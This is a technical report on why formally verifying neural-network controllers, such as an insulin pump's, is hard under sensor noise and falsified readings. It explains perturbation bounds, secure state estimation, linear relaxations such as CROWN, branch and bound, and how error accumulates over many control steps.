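# Formal verification of safe control under adversarial attacks and sensor noise: why it remains hard with current tools

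## The control loop, its unreliable readings and what a proof of safety must show

Formal verification of a control system uses mathematics and computation to try to prove that the system can never enter a state its designers have declared unsafe. Engineers mostly rely on simulation and testing instead. Those methods find many faults, but they cannot explore every possible scenario and so give no formal guarantee (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). This report covers a hard version of the problem, in which the controller is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical parameters fitted to data by training. The measurements it receives may also be wrong, because sensors are noisy or because somebody falsifies them.

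### The loop in an insulin pump

An automated insulin pump for people with type-1 diabetes has all the parts of a control loop. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, an algorithm computes a dose from the measurement, and the pump delivers the dose, which changes the patient's glucose and therefore the next measurement. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, uses this system as its introductory example. The algorithm in their example switches between several insulin levels, and a neural network controller would take the same place in the loop.

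The patient is the *plant*, the physical system under control. The *state* x is the list of quantities that the plant's equations need: the glucose level, the insulin already in the blood and so on. The algorithm has no access to x itself. It receives the *reading* x + δ, where δ is the error. The *controller* κ turns the reading into a *control input* u = κ(x + δ), here the dose. Meals and exercise also act on the patient, and they enter the equations as a *disturbance* w. One *control step* therefore takes the system from its present state to

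x(t+1) = f( x(t), κ(x(t) + δ(t)), w(t) ),

where f stands for the plant's equations.

The error δ appears only inside κ. The patient's body responds to the true glucose and to the dose it actually gets, so a false reading can do harm only by causing a wrong dose. For neural networks this gives a convenient division of labour. Sensor noise, imperfect estimates of the state and deliberate attacks often appear at the network's input, as Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, puts it, and the verifier has to work out which outputs they can produce. (Notation varies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, list δ among the arguments of f and add it to the controller's input only during training.)

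A safety property needs a set of permitted starting states, a safe region, limits on w and δ, and a *horizon* T, the number of control steps that the proof covers. The property holds if the state stays in the safe region at every step from 0 to T, for every permitted start and every sequence of disturbances and errors within the limits. For the pump, the safe region might be glucose below 260 mg/dl and the horizon 24 hours. The property is then false if even one permitted start, with one allowed combination of meals and sensor errors, leads to glucose of 260 mg/dl or more within 24 hours. Some papers require more than safety. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) also requires that the system end inside a goal region.

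A proof over a finite horizon, such as a day, does not cover the rest of a patient's life. Chen and Sankaranarayanan argue that this limit can be acceptable because many failures would show up within a known time if at all, and a model with drifting parameters may not stay valid forever. A guarantee without a time limit usually relies on an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If such a set contains all the permitted starting states and lies within the safe region, the system stays safe indefinitely.

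### What the errors may do

The modeller chooses the limits on δ, and most of a proof's practical value depends on that choice. A simplified model of the pump makes the effect of different limits easy to check. In this model, x is the deviation of glucose from its target in mg/dl, and each correction u(t) takes full effect immediately, so x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t). (Real glucose responds much more slowly.) The sensor is off by at most 10 mg/dl, which is the *perturbation bound*, the largest error that the proof has to cover.

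The usual model allows a new error at every time step, anywhere within the bound. Everett and colleagues describe measurement noise this way, with an unknown distribution but known, finite limits. The calculation uses only these limits, which can change over time. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) consider a lunar rover that loses track of its position in the dark. They let the bound grow by 0.1 metres in each direction and 0.02 radians of heading for every second since the rover last switched on its headlights.

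A badly calibrated sensor has an unknown but constant error, and a proof that covers only constant errors is much weaker than one that covers varying errors. A controller that removes one and a half times the deviation it reads overreacts, giving x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) − 1.5δ(t). If glucose starts on target and the error is a constant 10, glucose overshoots to 15 below target and then settles at 10 below. If the error instead flips between +10 and −10 at the worst moments, the swings grow towards 30 on either side. With a cautious controller that removes only half the deviation, both kinds of error push glucose towards the same limit of 10. To use the fact that the error is constant, a verifier has to carry δ as an extra, unchanging state variable, which enlarges the problem. Letting δ vary freely also covers the constant case, but the verifier may then reject a system that no constant error could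 harm.

Random noise with unbounded tails does not fit the property. If the noise follows a bell curve, errors of any size are possible, and for most systems "every sequence of errors" then includes one that causes a failure. The verifier has to cut off the tails and accept a guarantee that holds only while errors stay within the cutoff. Lin and colleagues do something close to this for an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera and a neural network. They collected the network's errors on a set of simulated runway images, chose bounds that contain a given share of those errors, and could prove safety for a share of up to 0.9968. The proof covers only errors inside the bounds. How much the rest matters depends on how errors are correlated over time. If each reading independently had a 0.9968 chance of falling inside the bounds, a hundred readings in a row would all fall inside only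 about 73 percent of the time. Errors from successive camera images are surely not independent, so that figure indicates only the order of magnitude.

No bound on δ applies to an attacker who takes complete control of a few sensors. The literature on secure state estimation instead limits how many sensors the attacker controls, but not how far their readings can be falsified. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) lets the attacker inject any value into at most q sensors, always the same ones, and assumes that the attacker knows the true state and the estimation method. Redundancy is then the only defence. If one glucose sensor reads 100 and another reads 200, nobody can tell which reading is false without a third sensor. Without noise, the state can be recovered exactly if and only if it can still be determined from the remaining readings after any 2q sensors are removed.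 If two different states gave the same readings on all the remaining sensors, the attacker could produce identical readings on the removed sensors too, by falsifying q of them under one state and the other q under the other.

Noise makes a corrupted sensor harder to identify, because uncorrupted sensors also disagree slightly and a small falsification can pass for noise. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example with three noisy sensors, any one of which may be corrupted, and shows that an estimator can still select two that are reliable enough to use. The resulting state estimate still has some error. If the estimator guarantees a bound on that error, the bound can serve as the perturbation bound for the control loop, and the safety proof then has two parts, one for the estimator and one for everything after it.

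Cameras are the hardest sensors to handle. A limit on how far each pixel may change works for an attacker who alters the image slightly, but it is a poor model of ordinary uncertainty about the scene. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, and that pixel limits wide enough to allow for this would be too loose to prove anything useful. They instead model how changes in the scene alter the image. In a simulated machine with two linked arms, they represent an uncertainty of 45 to 50 degrees in the first joint as a rotation of the picture of that arm, then use the rotation to compute limits for every pixel that account for how the pixels move together. The proof then depends on the map from state to image as well as on the controller and plant, so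 the verifier has to bound that map too.

Nobody has such a map in closed form for a real camera. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), several research groups therefore put a substitute model of the camera into the loop, and the error from the image layer then enters at every step. Estornell and colleagues caution that if the substitute is a trained network, the computed sets may fail to contain everything the real system can do. Lin and colleagues avoid images by treating the camera and estimator together as a bounded error added to the true state. This loses no generality as long as the bound covers every error that occurs in deployment, but a wide bound makes safety harder to prove.

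### Noise and attack under one bound

The same proof covers a noisy sensor and an intelligent attacker because the property quantifies over every sequence of errors within the bound. Whatever an attacker knows and however he reacts to the patient's state, his attack on any given day amounts to some sequence of numbers δ(0), δ(1), δ(2) and so on. If each number lies within the bound, the proof already covers the sequence, because the attacker's intention affects the plant and the controller only through these numbers. Wang and colleagues accordingly use a single bounded δ for both optimized attacks and random measurement noise. Lin and colleagues reason similarly that once the controller is fixed, only the disturbance and the error can vary, and they treat both as adversarial.

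A system that survives a great deal of random noise may still fail against a sequence of errors that would almost never occur by chance. A proof for bounded errors covers an attacker only if the attacker stays within the bound. In a replay attack, for example, the attacker feeds the controller old sensor readings in place of current ones. If glucose has risen by 80 mg/dl since the recording, then δ is −80 mg/dl, and a proof for errors of up to 10 mg/dl does not cover it.

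Using one bound for both noise and attacks also has a drawback, because a designer who cares only about noise may be asking for a stronger guarantee than they need. Noise that averages out over a few steps does little harm in practice, but the worst-case proof has to assume that every error pushes the system in the most damaging direction.

### Reachable sets and over-approximations

Infinitely many starts and error sequences can't be checked one at a time, so the standard approach is to track whole sets of states. The *reachable set* at step t contains every state that the system can be in at that step, over all permitted starts, disturbances and errors. The first reachable set is the set of permitted starts. Each later one contains every state that the system can reach in one step from the previous set, under any permitted δ and w. The system is safe up to the horizon exactly when none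 of these sets contains an unsafe state.

Computing reachable sets exactly is infeasible for most systems that contain a neural network, so a verifier computes an *over-approximation*, a simpler set, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the box avoids the unsafe region, the reachable set does too, so the proof holds for the exact system. The *over-approximation error* is the part of the box that the system cannot reach.

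In the simplified pump model, suppose the cautious controller, u = 0.5(x + δ), starts with glucose anywhere within 40 of its target. The exact next state is 0.5x − 0.5δ, which lies within 25 of the target. Suppose a verifier instead bounds the controller's output separately first. Over all starts and errors, the correction lies between −25 and 25. Subtracting any such correction from any starting value gives a range of 65 on either side of the target. That range is a valid over-approximation, but more than half of it is unreachable. It allows for a patient who is 40 above target and whose pump raises glucose by another 25, which this controller would never do. Everett and colleagues criticize earlier methods for applying both extremes of control at every state in this way, when hardly any real controller would produce both.

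A verification method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness is necessary for a proof, but it does not make a method useful by itself, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. The definitions differ somewhat between papers, mainly over false alarms. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound method to produce only genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs, whereas *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts a false report of a violation as a failure of completeness. This report follows the 2019 usage for soundness, so a sound method may still raise false alarms.

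Soundness is also relative to a model. If the equations f leave out something that real patients do, a theorem proved about the equations may be false for the patients. Althoff and colleagues therefore stress that the model has to capture all behaviours of the real system, usually by leaving some inputs and parameters uncertain. Many verifiers also bound the value that the controller network would compute in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network computes with rounded numbers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) questions whether the guarantee still holds after rounding.

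### Two ways for a proof to fail

If glucose levels more than 50 from the target are unsafe in the simplified model, the system is safe, because its exact reachable set extends only 25 on either side of the target. But the computed set extends 65 on either side and includes unsafe levels, so the verifier cannot certify the system.

A proof can therefore fail either because the system is unsafe or because the bounds are too loose to show that it is safe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show this ambiguity in the full insulin model. For one version of the control algorithm, the computed set stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours, which proves that the limit holds. For another version, the analysis could not establish this. That result alone does not show whether some pattern of meals and sensor errors would carry a patient past 260 mg/dl or whether the computed set was too wide.

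The right response is a different controller if the system is unsafe, or a better calculation if the bound is only loose. The over-approximation does not show which is the case, because it provides no concrete counterexample. A refutation consists of a permitted starting state, a sequence of disturbances and a sequence of measurement errors that together take the state out of the safe region, and anyone can check it by running the model. If a search finds no such run and the bounds cannot be tightened enough, the question stays open, sometimes for a long time. Verification tools do not always report this clearly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* notes that some return "violated" whenever the computed set extends outside the allowed region, even if the property holds.

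### Three meanings of "intractable"

Papers in this field often call a verification problem intractable, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

The most severe meaning is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance of the question in a finite number of steps. For many kinds of dynamical system, whether the system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, though limiting the question to a finite time horizon makes it decidable in some cases. Even without a method that works for every system, it may still be possible to prove that a particular pump is safe.

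A weaker meaning is *exponential in the worst case*. An algorithm exists, but on some inputs its running time multiplies each time the problem grows by a fixed amount. The search for falsified sensors illustrates this growth. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) starts from the obvious method, exhaustive search. If 5 of 20 sensors are falsified, there are 15,504 possible combinations, and if 10 of 40 are, there are about 848 million. Exact analysis of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network. That result concerns the worst network of each size, and a given controller may be far easier to analyze.

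The third meaning, *too slow on the problem at hand*, is the most common in practice. A particular tool, run on a particular system, either did not finish or produced bounds too loose to be useful. Everett and colleagues mean something like this when they call the exact calculation of the next reachable set "intractable in practice". Such a statement depends on the tool, the computer, the perturbation bound and the horizon, and it can go out of date.

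This report examines a claim made by Wang and colleagues in 2021. They could verify the safety of their trained controllers on test systems with correct readings, but under attacks and noise they could not accurately compute the *safe control rate*, the share of permitted initial states from which the system stays safe. They wrote that, with the formal techniques then current, the over-approximation error "cannot be effectively reduced within reasonable computation time". They were claiming that the problem was intractable in the sense that these techniques were too slow for it. They did not prove that every method must fail, so a better tool could disprove the claim for one system while it still holds for another.

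## Bounding the controller's output over a range of readings

A verifier must determine which control inputs a neural network controller could produce before it can analyze even one control step. In the simplified pump model, glucose starts within 40 mg/dl of its target and the sensor is off by at most 10 mg/dl, so the reading can be anywhere within 50 mg/dl of the target. With several sensors, the possible readings form a box with one range per sensor, which is the box of possible states widened on every side by the perturbation bound.

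Researchers developed most of the methods for networks of *ReLU neurons*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is off when z is negative, so it outputs zero, and on when z is positive, so it outputs z unchanged. A layer of these neurons turns an input vector x into ReLU(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds the weights and b the constants, and the next layer takes the result as input. If no neuron switched between on and off within the box, the network would be linear there and easy to bound exactly. The difficulty comes from *unstable* neurons, which are on for some readings in the box and off for others.

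A network with one reading and two neurons is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

This controller outputs 0 for negative readings, the reading itself between 0 and 0.5, and 0.5 for anything higher, like a pump that has reached its maximum dose. Its true output range is [0, 0.5].

### Interval arithmetic

The method that needs the least computation passes a lower and an upper limit for each value forward through the network. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with midpoint c and half-widths r, the layer's weighted sums have midpoint Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

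In the example, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic puts f in [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide as the true range. The output can never be −0.5, because the first neuron gives 0 only when the reading is zero or less, and the second gives 0.5 only when the reading is 1. This is the *dependency problem*, in which the calculation treats quantities that vary together as independent. It also caused the pump's bound to be 65 instead of 25.

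The size of the error depends on how a network computes f as well as on f itself. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give a construction that for this function is 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)). Here ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], the inner difference in [−0.5, 0.5], its ReLU in [0, 0.5], and the output in [0, 0.5], which is the exact range. The same idea works for every monotonic piecewise linear function of one variable. But training does not particularly favor this form, so a verifier usually has to handle a network that gives looser bounds.

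### Linear relaxation and CROWN

A *relaxation* replaces a nonlinear function with simple upper and lower bounds that hold over a range of inputs. For an unstable neuron whose weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the usual bounds are straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. Using two lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, gives a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Stable neurons are already linear, so they need no relaxation.

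In the example, the upper lines are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ (x + 1)/4. The largest value of f that the triangles allow is the maximum of (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5), which is 0.75 at x = 0.5. The smallest is the minimum of max(0, x) − (x + 1)/4, which is −0.25 at x = 0. The resulting range, [−0.25, 0.75], has half the excess width of the interval bounds because the calculation accounts for both neurons depending on the same x.

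Keeping the whole triangle for every neuron is expensive in a deep network. The verifier has to solve an optimization problem for each limit it needs, and a practical network can have millions of neurons. CROWN, the algorithm of Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps only one upper and one lower line per neuron, and then the answer has a closed form. To find an upper bound on an output F, it works backward:

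1. Write F as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Substitute the formula for the weighted sums inside those lines, which expresses the bound in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the reading x remains.

The outcome is a linear bound F(x) ≤ a·x + d that holds throughout the box. If the box has centre x₀ and extends ε in every direction, the bound's largest value is

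a·x₀ + d + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

Swapping the upper and lower lines in step 2 gives a lower bound. The lines depend on l and u for each neuron, which can be computed by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron.

Working backward matters because it adds up the contributions of the same reading through different neurons, so they can cancel before the bound is computed as a number. In the example, the upper bound is (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5), where α is the slope. Its largest value is 1 with α = 0, no better than interval arithmetic, and 1.5 with α = 1. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and leave 0.75, the best value the triangles allow. The best slope for the lower bound is 0.25, which gives −0.25. Early versions of the method typically used a fixed rule to set each slope to either 0 or 1. Their successor, α,β-CROWN, can tune the slopes (hence the α) and stop at any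 time, since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. The method also handles operations other than ReLU. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, list linear bounds for sines, divisions, products and many others. For a product xy with x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, one lower bound is l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y. The plant's equations can therefore go into the same calculation as the network. For the pump with the cautious controller, backward propagation through x − 0.5(x + δ) combines the two x terms first and gives the exact limit of 25.

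### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

No choice of slopes can make the bounds on f tighter than [−0.25, 0.75]. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing a ReLU's graph, so any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region allows everything the triangles allow.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including some that look quite different because they solve a dual form of the problem. To measure its effect, they computed the best possible bounds of this kind for a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. These bounds were only slightly better than those of a much faster existing method. The smallest harmful perturbation that an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times as large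 as the largest perturbation that the verifier could prove harmless. Some of this gap may exist because the attack missed smaller harmful perturbations. The limit also applies to controllers, but the size of the gap may differ because most controllers have far fewer inputs than image classifiers.

A specially built network avoided the problem for f, but this doesn't work for every function. Baader and colleagues prove that single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y). One such network computes y + ReLU(x − y). With x and y both between 0 and 1, the upper line gives y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. A controller that applies the larger of two corrections would have this problem.

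*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets around this limit by relaxing the weighted sum and the ReLU together, using the known range of each input, while still treating one neuron at a time. In the example above, this allows the bound ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y gives an upper bound of exactly 1. Other methods enclose several neurons jointly, and a joint enclosure of the two neurons in f would be exact.

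Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint enclosures also have a limit. In their example, the first layer has two outputs, and the pairs it can produce form a triangle with two spikes along the axes. Any convex region that contains this shape also contains the point (1, 1), which no input produces. The rest of the network would output 0 at that point, but the network's true minimum is 1. A layer-by-layer relaxation has to include the point, however many neurons it considers at once. Mao and colleagues show that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large, but that dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces restores exact bounds.

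### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* divides the box of readings into parts, bounds the output on each part, and divides again wherever the bound is still too loose. Suppose we want to prove that f never exceeds 0.6. The best single-neuron bound over the whole range is 0.75, which is too loose, but splitting the range at x = 0 gives a proof. For readings from −1 to 0, both neurons are off and f is exactly 0. For readings from 0 to 1, the first neuron is on and only the second is unstable, with upper line x/2. Then f is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together, the two halves give [0, 0.5], the true range.

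The same split does not improve the bound from interval arithmetic, which is still [−0.5, 1] on the right half. Even with 200 pieces of width 0.01, its upper limit is 0.51. A tighter bounding method takes more computation per piece but can need far fewer pieces, and most of the engineering in this field is about that trade-off.

α,β-CROWN puts these parts together. As Li and colleagues describe its usual procedure for control problems, it first searches for a counterexample, using the network's gradients to move trial readings towards a violation. If it finds none, it runs one pass of bound propagation over the whole box. Only if that is inconclusive does it start splitting, and it keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller boxes as it goes. It stops when it has proved the property on every piece, when it finds a violation, or when it runs out of time and returns "unknown".

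It matters a good deal which side of the box the verifier cuts. The simple rule is to cut the longest side. Another rule uses the linear bound a·x + d that the verifier has just computed, and cuts the side for which |aᵢ| times the length is largest, since the bound varies most in that direction. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule, though it isn't always better. Everett describes how to avoid unnecessary cuts when the aim is to find the full output range. The verifier first runs the network on random readings and notes the range of outputs. Any piece whose computed bounds already lie inside that range can't widen the answer, so the verifier doesn't need to split it.

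Each piece can be bounded independently, so α,β-CROWN can use graphics processors to process tens of thousands of pieces at once. This accounts for much of the change since the first exact verifiers. In 2017, Reluplex could take several hours to answer one question about a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Cutting the box works well when there are few readings. For a camera image with thousands of pixels, shrinking the box noticeably would take far too many cuts, so verifiers instead split on the neurons, assuming in one branch that an unstable neuron is on and in the other that it is off. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the extra parameters that carry these assumptions into the bounds.

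### Polynomial approximation

A different approach ignores the network's inner structure. Everett mentions several methods that replace the whole controller with a polynomial. ReachNN, a tool that Huang, Fan and colleagues published in 2019, does this with *Bernstein polynomials*. For a controller κ with one reading, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree m is

P(x) = Σ κ(k/m) · C(m, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, m,

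where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The verifier only has to run the network at m + 1 evenly spaced readings. It then uses P in place of κ and adds an error term large enough to cover the difference, so the result is sound. A polynomial combines easily with the plant's equations and preserves much of the relation between the state and the control input. It also makes no difference which kind of neurons the network has.

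The error term depends on the *Lipschitz constant* L, the greatest factor by which the controller can magnify a change in its reading. P(x) is a weighted average of sampled outputs, in which the output at k/m is weighted by the probability of getting k heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The fraction k/m differs from x by at most 1/(2√m) on average, and the output changes at most L times as much, so the error is at most L/(2√m). With d readings and degree m in each, the same argument gives (L/2)·√(d/m).

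The number of sample points needed for this bound grows quickly. With two readings, L = 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the degree has to be 50, which requires 51² = 2,601 points. Doubling L raises the degree to 200 and the number of points to 40,401. With four readings and L = 1, the grid needs about 104 million points. The formula overestimates the error. ReachNN can get a smaller error term by comparing P with the network at the centre of each cell of a fine grid, then adding the most that the difference could grow before the edge of the cell. But the cells have to shrink as L grows, and their number still increases exponentially with the number of readings. Widening the box has a similar effect to increasing L, because scaling the box to unit size multiplies L by its width.

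The verifier also has to find L, or at least an upper limit on it. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing L exactly is itself intractable in the worst case. A common shortcut is to multiply together the largest magnification of each layer. For f this gives 2, although the true constant is 1, and with L = 2 the degree formula gives four times the degree that f needs.

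### What the worst case means for a small controller

The basic question is whether any permitted reading puts the network's output in a given set, such as the set of dangerous doses. In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues claimed that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A yes answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

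The claim was right, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To make a yes answer easy to check, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a reading and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable reading always has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on. Once that pattern is fixed, the problem is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable reading, or show there is none, in polynomial time.

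To show that the problem is hard, both papers encode logic puzzles as networks, with one input for each true-or-false variable. The network must rule out every input value except 0 and 1, but the component Katz and colleagues used let other values through. Sälzer and Lange's replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, equals zero only at 0 and 1. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

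These hard networks have one input for every variable in the puzzle, whereas a controller might have four readings. Having few readings makes verification easier, but only to a limited extent. Froese and colleagues consider networks with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. Such a network has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, which a verifier can check one by one. With two hidden layers of 50 neurons, this bound is about 6 million for two readings and 39 trillion for four. The bound is polynomial in n for a fixed number of readings and layers, but Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do essentially better on every network, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Following the loop for several control steps means stacking copies of the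 network, which adds layers and raises the exponent. Schilling and Zimmermann report in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that with no limit on the number of steps, the question becomes undecidable even for trivial plants.

So there is probably no verifier that is fast on every controller, even among small ones. But if a controller's true output stays well below the limit, loose bounds on a few large boxes can be enough, without checking most of the linear pieces. The number of unstable neurons often matters more than the total number. With 10 unstable neurons, a verifier has to solve at most 1,024 linear programs, one for each on-off pattern, regardless of the size of the rest of the network. Training also affects speed. Salman and colleagues report that one exact method is fast on networks trained with a particular relaxation in mind and much slower on normally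 trained ones.

### Why a larger perturbation bound makes the result looser

CROWN's formula adds ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) to the bound, where ε is the perturbation bound. Some of that increase is genuine, since a larger error can move the output further. But ε also affects the lines that replace the neurons. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). If l and u both double, so does the gap. As the box grows, some neurons that were always on or always off also become unstable and need a relaxation.

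Both effects show up in f if the true state is exactly 0.75 and only the error varies:

| Error bound ε | Unstable neurons | True range | Best single-neuron relaxation | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 only | 0.5 only | [0.1, 0.9] |
| 0.5 | 1 | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1.25] |
| 1 | 2 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.16, 0.66] | [−1.25, 1.75] |
| 2 | 2 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.70, 1.20] | [−2.25, 2.75] |

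The relaxation is exact up to ε = 0.5. As ε grows from 1 to 2, the controller's true range doesn't change, but the computed range becomes more than twice as wide. A verifier could therefore prove the pump safe for a small sensor error but fail to prove it safe for a larger one, even though the controller's possible outputs are the same.

Splitting can remove this looseness, but it increases the number of cases. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, so going from 10 to 30 unstable neurons raises the maximum from about a thousand to about a billion. Many patterns can't occur (in f, the second neuron is never on while the first is off), and good bounds eliminate many others early. Cutting the box into pieces also increases the number of cases. With d readings, if the errors account for the whole width of the box, doubling ε means it takes 2ᵈ times as many pieces of the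 old size to cover the box. That is 16 times as many for four readings and 4,096 times as many for twelve.

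## Following the possible states through many control steps

An insulin pump that takes a reading every five minutes goes through 288 control steps in a day, but bounds on the controller's output cover only one step. To cover the whole day, a verifier has to work out which states the patient could reach under those outputs, then repeat the calculation from those states. An error that hardly matters in one step can grow a great deal over many.

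### One step and the next

The calculation starts from a set R that contains every permitted initial state. At each control step the verifier does the following:

1. It widens R by the perturbation bound, which gives all the possible readings.
2. It bounds the controller's output over those readings.
3. It puts the states, control inputs and disturbances through the plant's equations. If the equations are nonlinear, it replaces them with something simpler and adds a set large enough to cover the difference.
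4. It encloses the result in a set of a convenient shape, checks that set for unsafe states, and uses it as R for the next step.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction that such a calculation is sound. If the set R contains every state possible now, and no operation drops a possible outcome, the next R contains every state possible one step later. But nothing removes an unreachable state once it gets into R. The verifier can't distinguish it from a reachable one, so it computes its successors as well.

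Many plants also keep moving between readings, and could enter and leave the unsafe region before the next step. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) covers this interval with the convex hull of two successive sets (the smallest convex set that contains both), enlarged by a box to allow for curved paths.

### A loop with one state variable

A loop small enough to calculate by hand shows how the steps interact:

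x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.7(x + δ) and |δ| at most 0.1.

Here x⁺ is the next state. Left alone, the plant moves 20 percent further from zero at every step, and the controller pulls it back. Let r be the radius of the reachable set, meaning the greatest possible distance from zero. Substituting u into the plant's equation gives x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.7δ, so the true radius obeys

r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.07.

From a start of 0.1 it rises to 0.12, then 0.13, and settles at 0.14.

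Now suppose that the verifier computes a range for u and then forgets how u depends on x. The range extends 0.7(r + 0.1) on either side of zero, and adding it to 1.2x gives

r⁺ = 1.9r + 0.07.

The same starting radius of 0.1 grows to 0.26, 0.56, 1.14 and then 2.24, which is about 16 times the true radius after four steps. This is the dependency problem again, but a loop makes it much worse because each step multiplies the error accumulated so far by 1.9. A better network verifier would not help, because the range for u was already exact.

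Real tools have had this fault. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, observe that tools which bound a single component accurately give coarse results when chained into a loop, since most of the dependencies disappear on the way from one tool to the next. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, also find that such combinations become loose after a few control steps. (They call this the wrapping effect, a name that usually refers to an error in the shape of the set.)

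Passing along linear bounds for u, such as CROWN's, instead of a range fixes this. In this example, the bounds are −0.7x − 0.07 ≤ u ≤ −0.7x + 0.07, so the x terms combine and the calculation gives the true radius.

### Why fresh noise keeps the relaxation error alive

Most controllers are not linear, so even a verifier that keeps the dependency has to add some relaxation error. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that this error is 0.5(r + ε)², where ε is the perturbation bound. The factor 0.5 is made up. The square is realistic for smooth functions, because the gap between a smooth curve and its tangent grows roughly with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. The computed radius then obeys

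r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.7ε + 0.5(r + ε)².

Without noise, this becomes 0.5r + 0.5r², and every starting radius below 1 shrinks to zero. The relaxation error shrinks even faster than the set. With ε = 0.10, the computed radius settles at 0.3 for every starting radius below 0.5, compared with a true radius of 0.14. With ε = 0.12, the computed radius has no value at which it could settle, so it grows without limit, although the true radius settles at 0.168.

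| Control step | Computed, no noise | Computed, ε = 0.10 | Computed, ε = 0.12 | True, ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
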